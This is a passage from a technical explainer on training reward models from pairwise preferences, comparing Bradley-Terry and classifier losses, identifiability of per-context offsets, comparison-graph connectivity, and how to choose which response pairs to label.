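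With K = 1, the ranking loss is −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where r(x, y) = s(x, y) − log p_N(y). This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the real word as the winner and the noise word as the loser. The score differs from the log ratio of Pukdee and colleagues only by the term log Z(x), which is the same for every response in the context.

Ma and Collins prove that the ranking loss is consistent for any K, even if Z(x) varies with the context. Suppose that someone shuffles the candidates. The chance that candidate k is the real one is

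[ p(y_k | x) / p_N(y_k) ] / Σ_j [ p(y_j | x) / p_N(y_j) ]

Substituting the model for p puts a factor of 1/Z(x) in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The true scores therefore reproduce these probabilities exactly, even when Z(x) is unknown. The average ranking loss is a cross-entropy between the true probabilities and the model's, and it reaches its minimum only when the two agree for every set of candidates. Two scoring functions that give the same probabilities for every set can differ only by an amount that depends only on x, which does not affect p(y | x). Convergence from finite samples then follows under standard technical conditions.

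The same steps fail for the classification loss because Z(x) does not cancel in the probability that a single candidate is real, p(y | x) / ( p(y | x) + K p_N(y) ). The classifier uses one constant in place of log Z(x) for all contexts. It is consistent if Z(x) is constant, or if the scoring function is flexible enough to compute log Z(x) from the context and include it in the score. For a model with d parameters, requiring Z(x) to be constant imposes one constraint per context on d + 1 free numbers, so this generally won't hold by chance.

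Ma and Collins give a small counterexample with two contexts and two possible responses. The true probabilities of the responses are 1/4 and 3/4 in the first context and 1/2 each in the second. The model has one score for the first response in the first context and a single shared score for the other three combinations. It can represent the true probabilities exactly, with Z equal to 4 in the first context and 6 in the second. But the classifier can't adjust for Z, so it matches the shared score to the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 7/12. However much data it has, it then puts the odds in the first context at 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7, when the true odds are 1 to 3.

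One fix is to give the classifier a separate intercept for each context. In simulations with 16,000 examples, this reduced the classifier's error. But the error grew as the number of contexts rose from 100 to 400, because there were more intercepts to estimate, while the ranking loss was unaffected.

A flexible network may not need the repair. On a standard language-modelling test, the classification loss did better than the ranking loss, with a perplexity of 104.8 against 110.6 for the smallest network (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ma and Collins suggest that the network had learned to keep Z(x) roughly constant. When they added a penalty that encouraged this, the ranking loss's perplexity fell to 105.4, and with the same penalty it beat the classifier for both larger networks. How serious the classifier's theoretical weakness is therefore depends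 on how much the model can infer from the context.

### One example with three losses

Suppose each response has a known quality, and its true reward equals that quality. Prompt 1 always compares responses of quality 5 and 4, and prompt 2 always compares responses of quality 2 and 1. Both gaps are 1, so the better response wins 73.1% of the time for each prompt. The developer has unlimited labels but doesn't know how much quality matters, so they model the reward as w × quality and fit the slope w. The correct slope is 1.

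| Loss | Fitted slope | Implied chance that the better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (Bradley-Terry) | 1 | 73.1% |
| Classifier with one shared intercept | 0.19 | 54.7% |
| Classifier with an intercept for each prompt | 2 | 88.1% |

The pairwise loss looks only at the gap. It chooses w so that σ(w) = 0.731, which gives w = 1.

The classifier with a shared intercept is trained on four kinds of response. Those of quality 5 and quality 2 win 73.1% of the time, while those of quality 4 and quality 1 win 26.9%. A response of quality 2 wins far more often than one of quality 4 because it is compared with a weaker response. Quality therefore looks almost unrelated to winning, and the best-fitting slope is 0.19.

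Separate intercepts remove this confusion but create a different error. In prompt 1, the log odds of winning must be +1 at quality 5 and −1 at quality 4, so the slope is 2 instead of 1. Prompt 2 gives the same slope. The classifier reproduces all four win rates exactly, but its slope is wrong because it counts the two outcomes of a comparison as separate pieces of evidence, when one response's win is the other's loss.

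### The same problem in econometrics

Economists met this difficulty in panel data, which contain several observations of each person or firm. The model gives each one an intercept, called a fixed effect, for everything about it that stays the same. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 that such incidental parameters, which are not of interest but grow in number with the sample, can spoil the estimates of the parameters that are. Chamberlain (1980), in *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data*, notes that estimating both kinds jointly by maximum likelihood is in general inconsistent when the number of groups increases and the size of each group stays fixed. A preference dataset has this form, with prompts as the groups and two responses in each.

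The remedy is to condition on something that makes the intercept disappear. Imagine that a labeller gives each response a thumbs up independently, with probability σ( a(x) + r(x, y) ), where a(x) reflects how easy it is to please people in context x. Suppose that exactly one of two responses got a thumbs up. The odds that it was y1 and not y2 are

e^( a(x) + r(x, y1) ) / e^( a(x) + r(x, y2) ) = e^( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) )

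The intercept cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry probability. Economists call this method conditional logit, so the standard reward-model loss is conditional logit with groups of two. According to *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020), Erling Andersen proved in 1970 that the method is consistent, and Georg Rasch had anticipated him in 1961. The method also requires no assumption about how the intercepts are distributed (*Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects*, 2025), so a developer needn't know whether easy prompts are common or rare.

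The slope of 2 in the example follows a general rule. In MIT's course notes on *panel data*, the logit estimate with a fitted intercept per group converges to twice the true slope. When each pair has one winner and one loser, the best intercept places the pair's two log odds at plus and minus half the fitted gap, so the pair's loss is −2 log σ( gap / 2 ). This is twice the pairwise loss at half the gap, so the fitted slope is exactly double the pairwise estimate in any dataset. Abrevaya's *The equivalence of two estimators of the fixed-effects logit model* (1997) is the standard reference for this relation.

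The distortion shrinks as groups get larger. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect* (2018) cites simulations in which estimates with a separate intercept for each group are essentially unbiased once groups have about 20 observations. A developer with 20 or more rated responses to every prompt could therefore use a classifier with an intercept per prompt and get little bias. The pairwise loss is the better choice when each prompt has two responses.

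Conditional logit has its own weakness, which is that its loss may have no minimum on a finite sample. This happens when some setting of the model's parameters scores every observed winner above its loser, because scaling up all the scores then always reduces the loss. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* gives an artificial dataset on which the statistics program Stata stops after some iterations and prints meaningless estimates. A neural network with billions of parameters can usually fit every label in its training set, so reward models routinely have this problem. The size of the gaps between their scores then depends partly on when training stops. The consistency theorems don't rule this out, because they assume unlimited data and a fixed family of models.

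### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They therefore propose training it to maximise order consistency with the labels, the share of labelled pairs that the model ranks the same way as the labeller. They consider it unnecessary to predict well-calibrated probabilities, which is potentially a harder problem.

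Their bound for noisy labels assumes that a labeller has at least a 0.5 probability of picking the truly better response, and that this probability increases with the reward gap. Suppose the model matches a share 1 − δε of the labels, with δ below 1 and ε below 0.15, and labellers are right with probability at least √(1 − 3ε + ε²) + ε on all but a share κ of pairs. Then the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of all pairs correctly.

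The guarantee is very weak. If the model matches 99% of the labels, the most favourable split is ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.2. The guarantee then requires labellers to be right at least 97.3% of the time, and with κ = 0 it ensures only that the model orders 60% of pairs correctly. For the bound to exceed 50% of pairs, the model must match over 98.4% of the labels. Simple counting gives a stronger bound. The model is right whenever the label is right and the model matches it, which happens for at least 96.3% of pairs with the same figures.

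The underlying idea is sounder than the bound. If labellers are right 75% of the time on every pair, a model matches 75% of the labels on the pairs it orders correctly and 25% on the others. The true order therefore maximises agreement even though the labels are noisy, and a model that matches 73% of them orders only 4% of pairs incorrectly. The useful measure is how close the model comes to the highest attainable agreement, which a developer can estimate by having several people label the same pairs.

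Sun and colleagues also prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model converges on the true reward gaps when a neural network computes the score from a fixed embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response. Their bound on the error in the probabilities, measured by a truncated form of KL divergence, shrinks with the number of comparisons n roughly as

n^( −(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d) )

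where β measures how smooth the true reward is and α, between 0 and 1, measures how seldom preferences are nearly unanimous. With β = 2, α = 1 and d = 4, the exponent is −1/2, and halving the bound takes four times as many labels. With d = 1,000, which is a modest size for an embedding, the exponent is about −0.004 and halving the bound takes around 10^75 times as many. Reward models evidently learn much faster than that, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer than 1,000 directions in the embedding. The theorem establishes that the method converges in principle, but it can't tell a developer how many labels to buy.

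Sun and colleagues propose the win/lose classifier as an alternative, using its log odds of winning as the reward. Any standard classification method works, including decision trees, which are hard to train with a pairwise loss. The full version of their paper connects the two approaches. When a response is compared with randomly drawn opponents y′, its chance of winning is the average of σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) over those opponents. They prove that the log odds of winning are at least r(x, y) minus a constant. The chance of winning also increases with r(x, y), so a classifier that learned these win rates perfectly would order the responses correctly. However, when both responses always come from the same context, the constant differs between contexts and the classifier has to infer it from the prompt, which is the condition that Ma and Collins identified.

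Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a range of label counts and error rates. They used an existing reward model's scores as the ground truth, and simulated annotators labelled pairs according to those scores with added noise. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the original reward model scored that response. The classifiers did better overall and, at a fixed noise level, at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell faster as errors increased.

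Real labels are probably noisier than that. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would mean about 16% of labels were wrong if all pairs were equally hard. That is in the range where the classifiers won. Their win is more surprising because the simulated annotators chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true gap and β here sets their reliability. These are Bradley-Terry preferences, so the Bradley-Terry model lost even though it had the correct form. Its disadvantage must come from learning with limited data, which consistency theorems don't cover. The experiments don't show why limited data hurts it more.

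The setting also favoured the classifiers in other ways. Picking the best of 500 responses depends only on how the scores rank them, so errors in the size of the gaps between scores didn't count against the classifiers. The reward models were small networks and decision trees that took fixed embeddings as input, whereas developers usually train the whole language model. None of the labels came from humans.

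Separating the two goals removes much of the apparent conflict with the consistency results. In the example with prompts 1 and 2, all three losses give a positive slope and so rank every pair correctly, even though their probabilities range from 54.7% to 88.1%. Best-of-n sampling would therefore pick the same response with any of them. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by e^(gap/β), where β is now the weight of the penalty. At β = 1, this factor is 2.7 for the pairwise loss, 1.2 for the classifier with a shared intercept and 7.4 for the one with separate intercepts. A developer who tunes β by trial and error would correct for such a uniform distortion without noticing it.

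A classifier can also get the order wrong. Suppose that the true reward is accuracy plus clarity. Let the qualities in the example be accuracy scores, with clarity fixed at 3, and add a third prompt with two responses of accuracy 3 whose clarity is 3.5 and 2.5. The pairwise loss gives accuracy and clarity the correct weight of 1 each. The classifier with a shared intercept still gives accuracy a weight of 0.19 but gives clarity a weight of 2, because typical accuracy differs between prompts and typical clarity doesn't. Now suppose that one of two new responses to the same prompt is a full point more accurate and the other is half a point clearer. The true reward is 0.5 higher for the more accurate response, but the classifier computes the gap as 0.19 − 1.0 = −0.81 and ranks the clearer one higher. Neither more labels nor a different β would change this ranking.

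A network could avoid this error if it could tell from the prompt how accurate responses to it tend to be, and current large models probably can in part. The pairwise loss doesn't depend on that ability, so it is the safer default, particularly when the scores will be used in reinforcement learning. Given the experiments of Sun and colleagues, it is reasonable to try a classifier when labels are noisy and the scores will be used only for best-of-n sampling. If the data consist of separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the developer can still use conditional logit by pairing each liked response with a disliked one from the same context, though this discards contexts in which every response got the same rating.

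## Choosing which pairs to label, and how many

A loss that would recover the true preferences from unlimited labels can still do badly with a limited number, and how badly depends partly on which pairs are labelled. A typical dataset compares each response once, so 100,000 responses come with 50,000 labels. Estimating a separate score for each of N responses from randomly chosen pairs takes on the order of N log N comparisons, or about 1.15 million for 100,000 responses. Sun and colleagues explain the figure by analogy with quicksort, a sorting algorithm that needs about that many comparisons on average even when every comparison is correct.

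A reward model can learn from far fewer labels because it doesn't estimate each score separately. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and response. The gap between two responses' rewards is then the same weighted sum of the differences in their features, so training on 50,000 labels means estimating d weights instead of 100,000 scores. If thousands of pairs differ in whether the response answers the question, they all help to estimate that feature's weight, even though no response appears in more than one pair.

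This assumes that responses with similar features should get similar rewards. Sun and colleagues formalise this by requiring the reward to be a smooth function of the embedding. If the embedding doesn't encode whether a citation is genuine, for example, no number of labels will teach the model to reward genuine citations over fake ones. The features must also carry over between contexts. A weight for brevity learned from factual questions will produce the wrong rewards for stories, unless the features also represent the kind of request.

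### The comparison graph

A comparison graph shows what a set of labels can determine without help from features. Each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that a labeller has compared. Responses to different contexts are never joined, so the graph has at least one separate piece per context. With one pair per context, a dataset of 50,000 pairs forms 50,000 unconnected lines.

Even within a single context, a connected graph doesn't guarantee usable scores. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, give the example of a response that wins all its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so its best-fitting score is infinite. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist, and are unique once the zero point is fixed, exactly when, for every division of the responses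 into two groups, some response in the first group has beaten some response in the second. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition for a graph with an arrow from each winner to the loser, where it must be possible to get from any response to any other by following arrows.

The condition requires labels that conflict. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the labels agree and no finite estimate exists, because A never loses. If C beats A instead, the labels form a cycle and a finite estimate exists, with all three scores equal. A dataset that compares each response only once fails the condition, because every winner is undefeated.

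This is a special case of conditional logit's finite-sample problem, in which every response has its own weight. Finite estimates are much easier to obtain with a modest number of shared features, because labels on different responses can then push the same weight in opposite directions.

Bong and Rinaldo also estimate how many labels make Ford's condition likely to hold. They weight each comparison in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This factor is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0025 at a reward gap of 6, where the better response almost always wins. For d responses of equal quality, with every pair compared equally often, their result requires 4(d − 1) log d labels. With 100 responses to one prompt, that is 1,824 labels, and the condition then holds with at least 80% probability.

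### What the second eigenvalue measures

Two connected graphs can differ in how accurately they determine the scores. The standard comparison uses each graph's Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per response. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that response took part in, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between the row's response and the column's response. If labellers compare A with B once and B with C once, the rows for A, B and C are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

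Suppose the estimated scores of A, B and C are off by v_A, v_B and v_C. Multiplying the Laplacian on both sides by the vector v of these errors gives the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all compared pairs, which measures how much the errors change the score gaps within those pairs. Each eigenvalue is the value of this sum when v is the corresponding eigenvector, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1.

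| Pairs compared | Eigenvalues | Second eigenvalue per label |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C (a chain) | 0, 1, 3 | 0.5 |
| A–B, B–C and A–C (a triangle) | 0, 3, 3 | 1 |
| A–B only | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |

The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding the same number to every score changes no gap. The second-smallest corresponds to the remaining error that is hardest to detect. In the chain, this error puts A too high and C too low by 0.71 each and leaves B correct. Each judged gap is off by 0.71, so the squared errors sum to 1, while the unjudged A–C gap is off by 1.41. The triangle also compares A and C directly, which adds 2 to the sum. When only A and B have been compared, C's score can change without affecting the judged gap, so the second eigenvalue is also zero.

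In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved that the expected squared error, summed over d responses, is at most a constant times d / (λ₂n), where n is the number of labels and λ₂ is the second eigenvalue divided by n. The bound for a chain is therefore twice the bound for a triangle with the same number of labels.

The actual difference is smaller. With three equally good responses and 300 labels, the chain puts 150 labels on each of its two pairs, which gives the A–B and B–C gaps a standard error of about 0.16. The A–C gap is the sum of those two, so its standard error is 0.23. The triangle puts only 100 labels on each pair, but each gap can also be estimated through the third response, so all three have a standard error of 0.16. The triangle therefore estimates the A–C gap more precisely without making the other two less precise, and the chain's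 total squared error is a third higher.

### Connectivity and margin in models with features

The second eigenvalue describes separate scores. Pukdee and colleagues extend it to any family of scoring functions, including neural networks. Their connectivity degree is

λ_conn = min over f, g of ( average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs ) / ( variance of f − g over test responses )

where f and g are two scoring functions in the family, Δf and Δg are their reward gaps, and the variance is taken within each context and then averaged. A low value means that two models can nearly agree on every training pair and still disagree about the responses that matter. If the two responses in every training pair had the same length, for instance, models with different weights for length would agree on all the training pairs, and the connectivity would be zero. For separate scores and a uniform test distribution,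 the degree equals the number of responses times the second eigenvalue per label, which gives 1.5 for the chain and 3 for the triangle.

Accuracy also depends on the margin, which is the size of the true gap. A model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap. From this fact Pukdee and colleagues derive a bound that holds for any threshold k, with high probability over the sample of labels:

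accuracy ≥ ( share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k ) − C / ( k² λ_conn )

C is larger for more flexible model families and smaller when there are more labels. The subtracted term is an upper limit on the average squared error in the gaps, divided by k². Suppose k is 0.5, 80% of test pairs have gaps of at least that size, and the limit on the error is 0.05. The bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.8 − 0.05/0.25 = 60%. Doubling the connectivity would halve the limit and raise the guarantee to 70%. C typically falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the limit through labelling alone would take four times as many labels. Because the constants in C are unknown, the bound is useful as a guide to what to improve, but not for predicting a particular model's accuracy.

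Pukdee and colleagues tested the two factors on synthetic data with 16 responses per context. They first replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the narrowest gaps. Accuracy increased most with few labels and on the pairs whose original scores were closest.

They then varied the losing responses by drawing them from a distribution proportional to e^(αr), where r is the true score, so a positive α favours strong losers (hard negatives) and a negative α favours weak ones (easy negatives). Connectivity was 3.28 with uniformly drawn losers, peaked at 3.97 for α = −0.5, and fell to 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

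This is weaker evidence against easy negatives than it appears. To keep the target scores fixed, the experiment draws winners from a distribution proportional to e^((α+1)r). At α = −16, the winners are nearly as bad as the losers, and at α = 16 both are excellent. Connectivity is low in both cases because every comparison falls at one end of the quality range, unlike when a developer pairs a strong response with a weak one. Connectivity peaks at α = −0.5, where the winners lean toward high quality and the losers toward low quality by equal amounts.

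Margin and connectivity can also conflict. When Pukdee and colleagues multiplied all the true scores by a larger factor, the gaps widened but the winners concentrated on a few top responses, so the comparisons covered less of the range. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity then improved accuracy, but it didn't help when the gaps were small, because the narrow margins were the main obstacle.

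### Evidence from four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and trained a linear reward model on each set, using fixed embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, that an existing reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
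|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit posts) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but beats the two safety-related datasets, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback does best, with less connectivity than SHP but a larger margin. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that both margin and connectivity matter.

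Four datasets can't establish this. A linear formula with a term for each factor has three adjustable numbers, which leaves only one dataset to test it. UltraFeedback also has the advantage of matching the test set, and the datasets differ in subject matter and in who labelled them. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet its accuracy is no higher. The margins come from the trained models, so they are partly a result of training, not an independent cause of its success.

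The connectivity figures are hard to interpret. By definition, the degree is 1 when training and test pairs follow the same distribution, but the value for UltraFeedback is 0.0009. This may be because the calculation depends on the single worst direction among thousands of embedding dimensions, which is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. A more convincing test would select different pairs from the same dataset, keeping the labellers and subject matter constant.

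### Choosing pairs before any labels exist

Human labels cost far more than extra responses from a language model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating many responses per prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. The method selects all the pairs before labelling begins, which suits teams that send annotators work in large batches.

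Their analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the reward and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to it. The aim is to get the trained model as close as possible to the best achievable value of the penalised objective. Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

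tr( I Σ⁻¹ ) / n

and that no method of estimation can improve on this by more than a constant factor, on average over the possible true preferences. The matrix I measures how strongly each direction in the model's parameters affects its output probabilities, and Σ measures how much the chosen pairs differ in each direction. The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Suppose two features have sensitivities of 4 and 1 in I, and each available pair differs by one unit in just one of them. If a share s of the labels goes to the first feature, the trace is 4/s + 1/(1 − s). An even split gives 8 + 2 = 10. The best split gives two-thirds of the labels to the first feature, for a total of 6 + 3 = 9, so it needs 10% fewer labels for the same bound. Putting every label on the more important feature would make the trace infinite, because the labels would not determine the other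 weight.

Both matrices can depend on the parameters that training is meant to find. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead and prove that little is lost if training doesn't change them much. The matrix Σ also omits the factor p(1 − p), which their proof absorbs into the constants. The method may therefore use labels on pairs whose responses look very different but whose winner is obvious.

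In simulations, the designs based on the starting model did nearly as well as those based on the true parameters, and both beat uniform sampling. Sampling responses from the starting model itself did poorly and hardly improved with more labels, which matters because ordinary data collection samples responses in much the same way. But the simulated starting model strongly favoured a few responses, and sampling from a less concentrated model should do less harm.

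Han and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. In one test, they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In the other, they kept 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses to each. Both methods gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary selection. They also selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4.1 picked the resulting model's answers more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

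The language models in these tests had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and arbitrary selection is a weak baseline. The theory is also about the language model that DPO produces, so a standalone reward model used for best-of-n sampling might benefit from different pairs.

### How far apart the two responses should be

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for selecting pairs and tested the resulting data separately on reward models and DPO. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and a set of small networks predicted each response's reward and how uncertain that prediction was. A selection rule then picked a pair, and a language model labelled it. The table gives results for six of the rules, as gains over the untrained starting model.

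| Selection rule | Pair selected | Reward-model gain | Average DPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are probably good | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |
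| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model's response over a small one's | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Double Thompson sampling is good at finding the best response, but it tends to pair two strong responses, and a reward model learns less from those pairs than from random ones. Random selection is generally a strong baseline for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on the reward-model test as noise, and by that standard InfoMax did no better than random selection.

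DeltaQwen uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It gave the best DPO results but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the responses. One would also expect this result if the reward model had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, pairing the best of ten responses with the worst worked well, but when they paired the two middle-ranked responses, the reward model often failed to improve best-of-n selection. Randomly drawn pairs had average reward gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs. The success of wide gaps seems to conflict with the advice from their convergence theory, which is to use pairs that are fairly close in reward.

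A short calculation reconciles the two. Suppose quality has a true weight of 1, and a pair differs in quality by z. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one label gives about the weight is z²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This rises from 0.06 at a gap of 0.5 to 0.20 at a gap of 1, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 at a gap of 6. Labels on nearly tied pairs add little information because the responses hardly differ in quality, and labels on very lopsided pairs add little because the outcome is almost certain in advance. Random pairs from a single language model probably fall well below the best gap, so choosing pairs with wider gaps should usually help.

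Whether active selection is worthwhile is still unsettled. Melikidze and colleagues found that, on prompts from Skywork, a dataset curated for training reward models, the original pairs produced better reward models than pairs chosen by any rule they tried. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with an uncertainty-based rule at an equal labelling budget and found that random selection was hard to beat. The rule's final step picks the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Human labellers also make more mistakes than a language model that scores each response consistently. A developer can check a rule directly, as in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), by training one reward model on the selected pairs and another on random pairs, having each choose from eight responses to held-out prompts, and comparing how much each gains over picking a response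 at random.

### More contexts or more responses per context

With a fixed budget, a developer can label one pair in each of many contexts or several pairs in each of fewer contexts. Suppose the aim is to learn the average effect of some feature, and its true effect varies between contexts with variance τ² in ways the model can't predict. If one label estimates the effect within a context with variance σ², then C contexts with k independent labels each give an average with variance

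τ²/C + σ²/(Ck)

If the total number of labels, Ck, is fixed, the second term is constant and the first falls as C grows, so one label per context is best if reading a new context takes no time. If reading a new context takes as long as c comparisons, the best number of labels per context is √(cσ²/τ²). If σ² is nine times τ², that is three labels for a short prompt that takes as long to read as one comparison, and six for a document that takes as long as four comparisons.

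Labels within a context may add less than this formula implies, because they often involve the same responses. The InstructGPT team found that a reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings together, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in one batch. Rankings still save effort, since ordering nine responses is much faster than judging 36 pairs separately. A sensible default is to generate many responses for each context, label one pair with a moderately large predicted gap, and spend the rest of the budget on new contexts.

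Some contexts should nevertheless have at least three responses, with separate labels for every pair. If the comparison graph has no closed loops, separate scores can reproduce any pairwise percentages exactly, except 0% and 100%, so the data can't show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Collecting rankings instead doesn't solve this, because a single ranking can never contain a cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C equally often, but A beats C only 75% of the time instead of the predicted 88.1%. With 100 labels on each pair, the discrepancy would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is enough to detect it in most cases. This takes 300 labels per context, so it is practical for only a few contexts.

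## What comparisons within a context cannot determine

Unlimited labels for every pair of responses in every context would determine how often annotators prefer each response to every other response in the same context. They would not determine the zero point of the scores, and they would determine the unit only under an assumption about how noisy the annotators are. Some uses of a reward model, such as filtering a dataset by score, depend on both the zero point and the unit, while others depend on neither.

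### A free constant in every context

Take any reward model r and any function c of the context alone, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) = r(x, y1) + c(x) − r(x, y2) − c(x) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

σ( r′(x, y1) − r′(x, y2) ) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) )

Two reward models whose scores differ only by an offset for each context x give every within-context comparison the same probability, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. The offset is also the only thing these comparisons leave undetermined. Because σ is strictly increasing, two models that agree on every probability agree on every score gap, so their scores differ by the same amount for all responses to x. This assumes that the comparison graph connects all the responses to a context. If the graph splits into separate pieces, each piece has its own offset.

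The players in a chess league form a single pool, so adding the same constant to all their ratings doesn't change any predicted result. In a preference dataset that compares responses only within a prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary constant, so a dataset with 50,000 prompts has 50,000 of them.

Ma and Collins state the condition under which the problem disappears. Let s(x, y; θ) be a scoring function with parameters θ, and let θ* be their true value. The condition is that no θ other than θ* satisfies s(x, y; θ) − s(x, y; θ*) = c(x) for every x and y, where c(x) is an offset that depends only on x. They prove that with unlimited data the ranking loss has a single best θ exactly when this condition holds.

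The model w × quality satisfies the condition, provided that quality varies within some context. Adding a term v × prompt length breaks it, because both responses have the same prompt, so the term cancels. A language model that reads the prompt can compute its length and many other features of it, so ordinary reward models presumably fail the condition. Even when a model satisfies it, the scores are comparable across contexts only by assumption. The model w × quality ranks a response of quality 5 to one prompt above a response of quality 4 to another, although no labeller compared the two. The ranking follows from the developer's decision to leave out terms that depend only on the prompt.

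### Matching data to uses

A quantity that the data leave undetermined matters only if the use of the reward function depends on it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function that maps a reward function to the unlimited data it would generate, and a use as a function that maps a reward function to an outcome, such as a trained policy. The source is sufficient for the use if any two reward functions that generate the same data also lead to the same outcome. For Bradley-Terry comparisons within contexts, the test is therefore whether adding c(x) to the reward changes the outcome.

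Their theorems concern agents that move through a series of states and collect reward at each step. In that setting, one harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. γ is the discount rate, and Φ is any function of the state that equals zero where an episode ends. If the state is a prompt x and a single response ends the episode, then Φ(s′) is zero and shaping subtracts Φ(x) from every score in context x, so the context offset is the one-step case of potential shaping.

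Skalse and colleagues also consider a labeller who compares complete episodes with different starting points. Apart from rewards that the agent can never reach, these comparisons leave undetermined only the shapings in which Φ has the same value at every starting state. For a chatbot, the only unknown would be one constant for the whole dataset. Comparisons with an empty episode, whose total reward is zero by definition, would fix that constant too. The thousands of free offsets therefore come from the rule that labellers compare only responses to the same context. Comparing across contexts, such as an answer about tax with an answer about the sky, would remove them if people could judge such pairs reliably.

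### What sets the offset in a trained model

A trained network outputs definite numbers, so something other than the labels must set c(x). In a linear model with fixed features, each labelled pair changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two responses' features. A feature that depends only on the prompt has a difference of zero, so its weight stays at its random starting value unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero. A feature that varies within contexts, such as whether the response answers the question, gets its weight from the comparisons. It then raises the average score in contexts where most responses have it.

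In a fine-tuned language model the features change too, and the offsets move as a by-product of learning to rank. Similar prompts produce similar hidden states, so they should get similar offsets, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and scored them with three Bradley-Terry reward models. They then tried to predict the mean score for a prompt from an embedding of the prompt alone. With one of the reward models, a linear predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variation on new prompts, which would have been much harder if the offsets were arbitrary.

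Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that training on many prompts with few responses each pushes a pretrained network towards a single scale. They also suggest that refusals get low scores whatever the prompt, which links scores across contexts. They call both ideas speculation. Offsets can also be predictable without being correct, as they would be if a reward model took a point off every response to a coding question.

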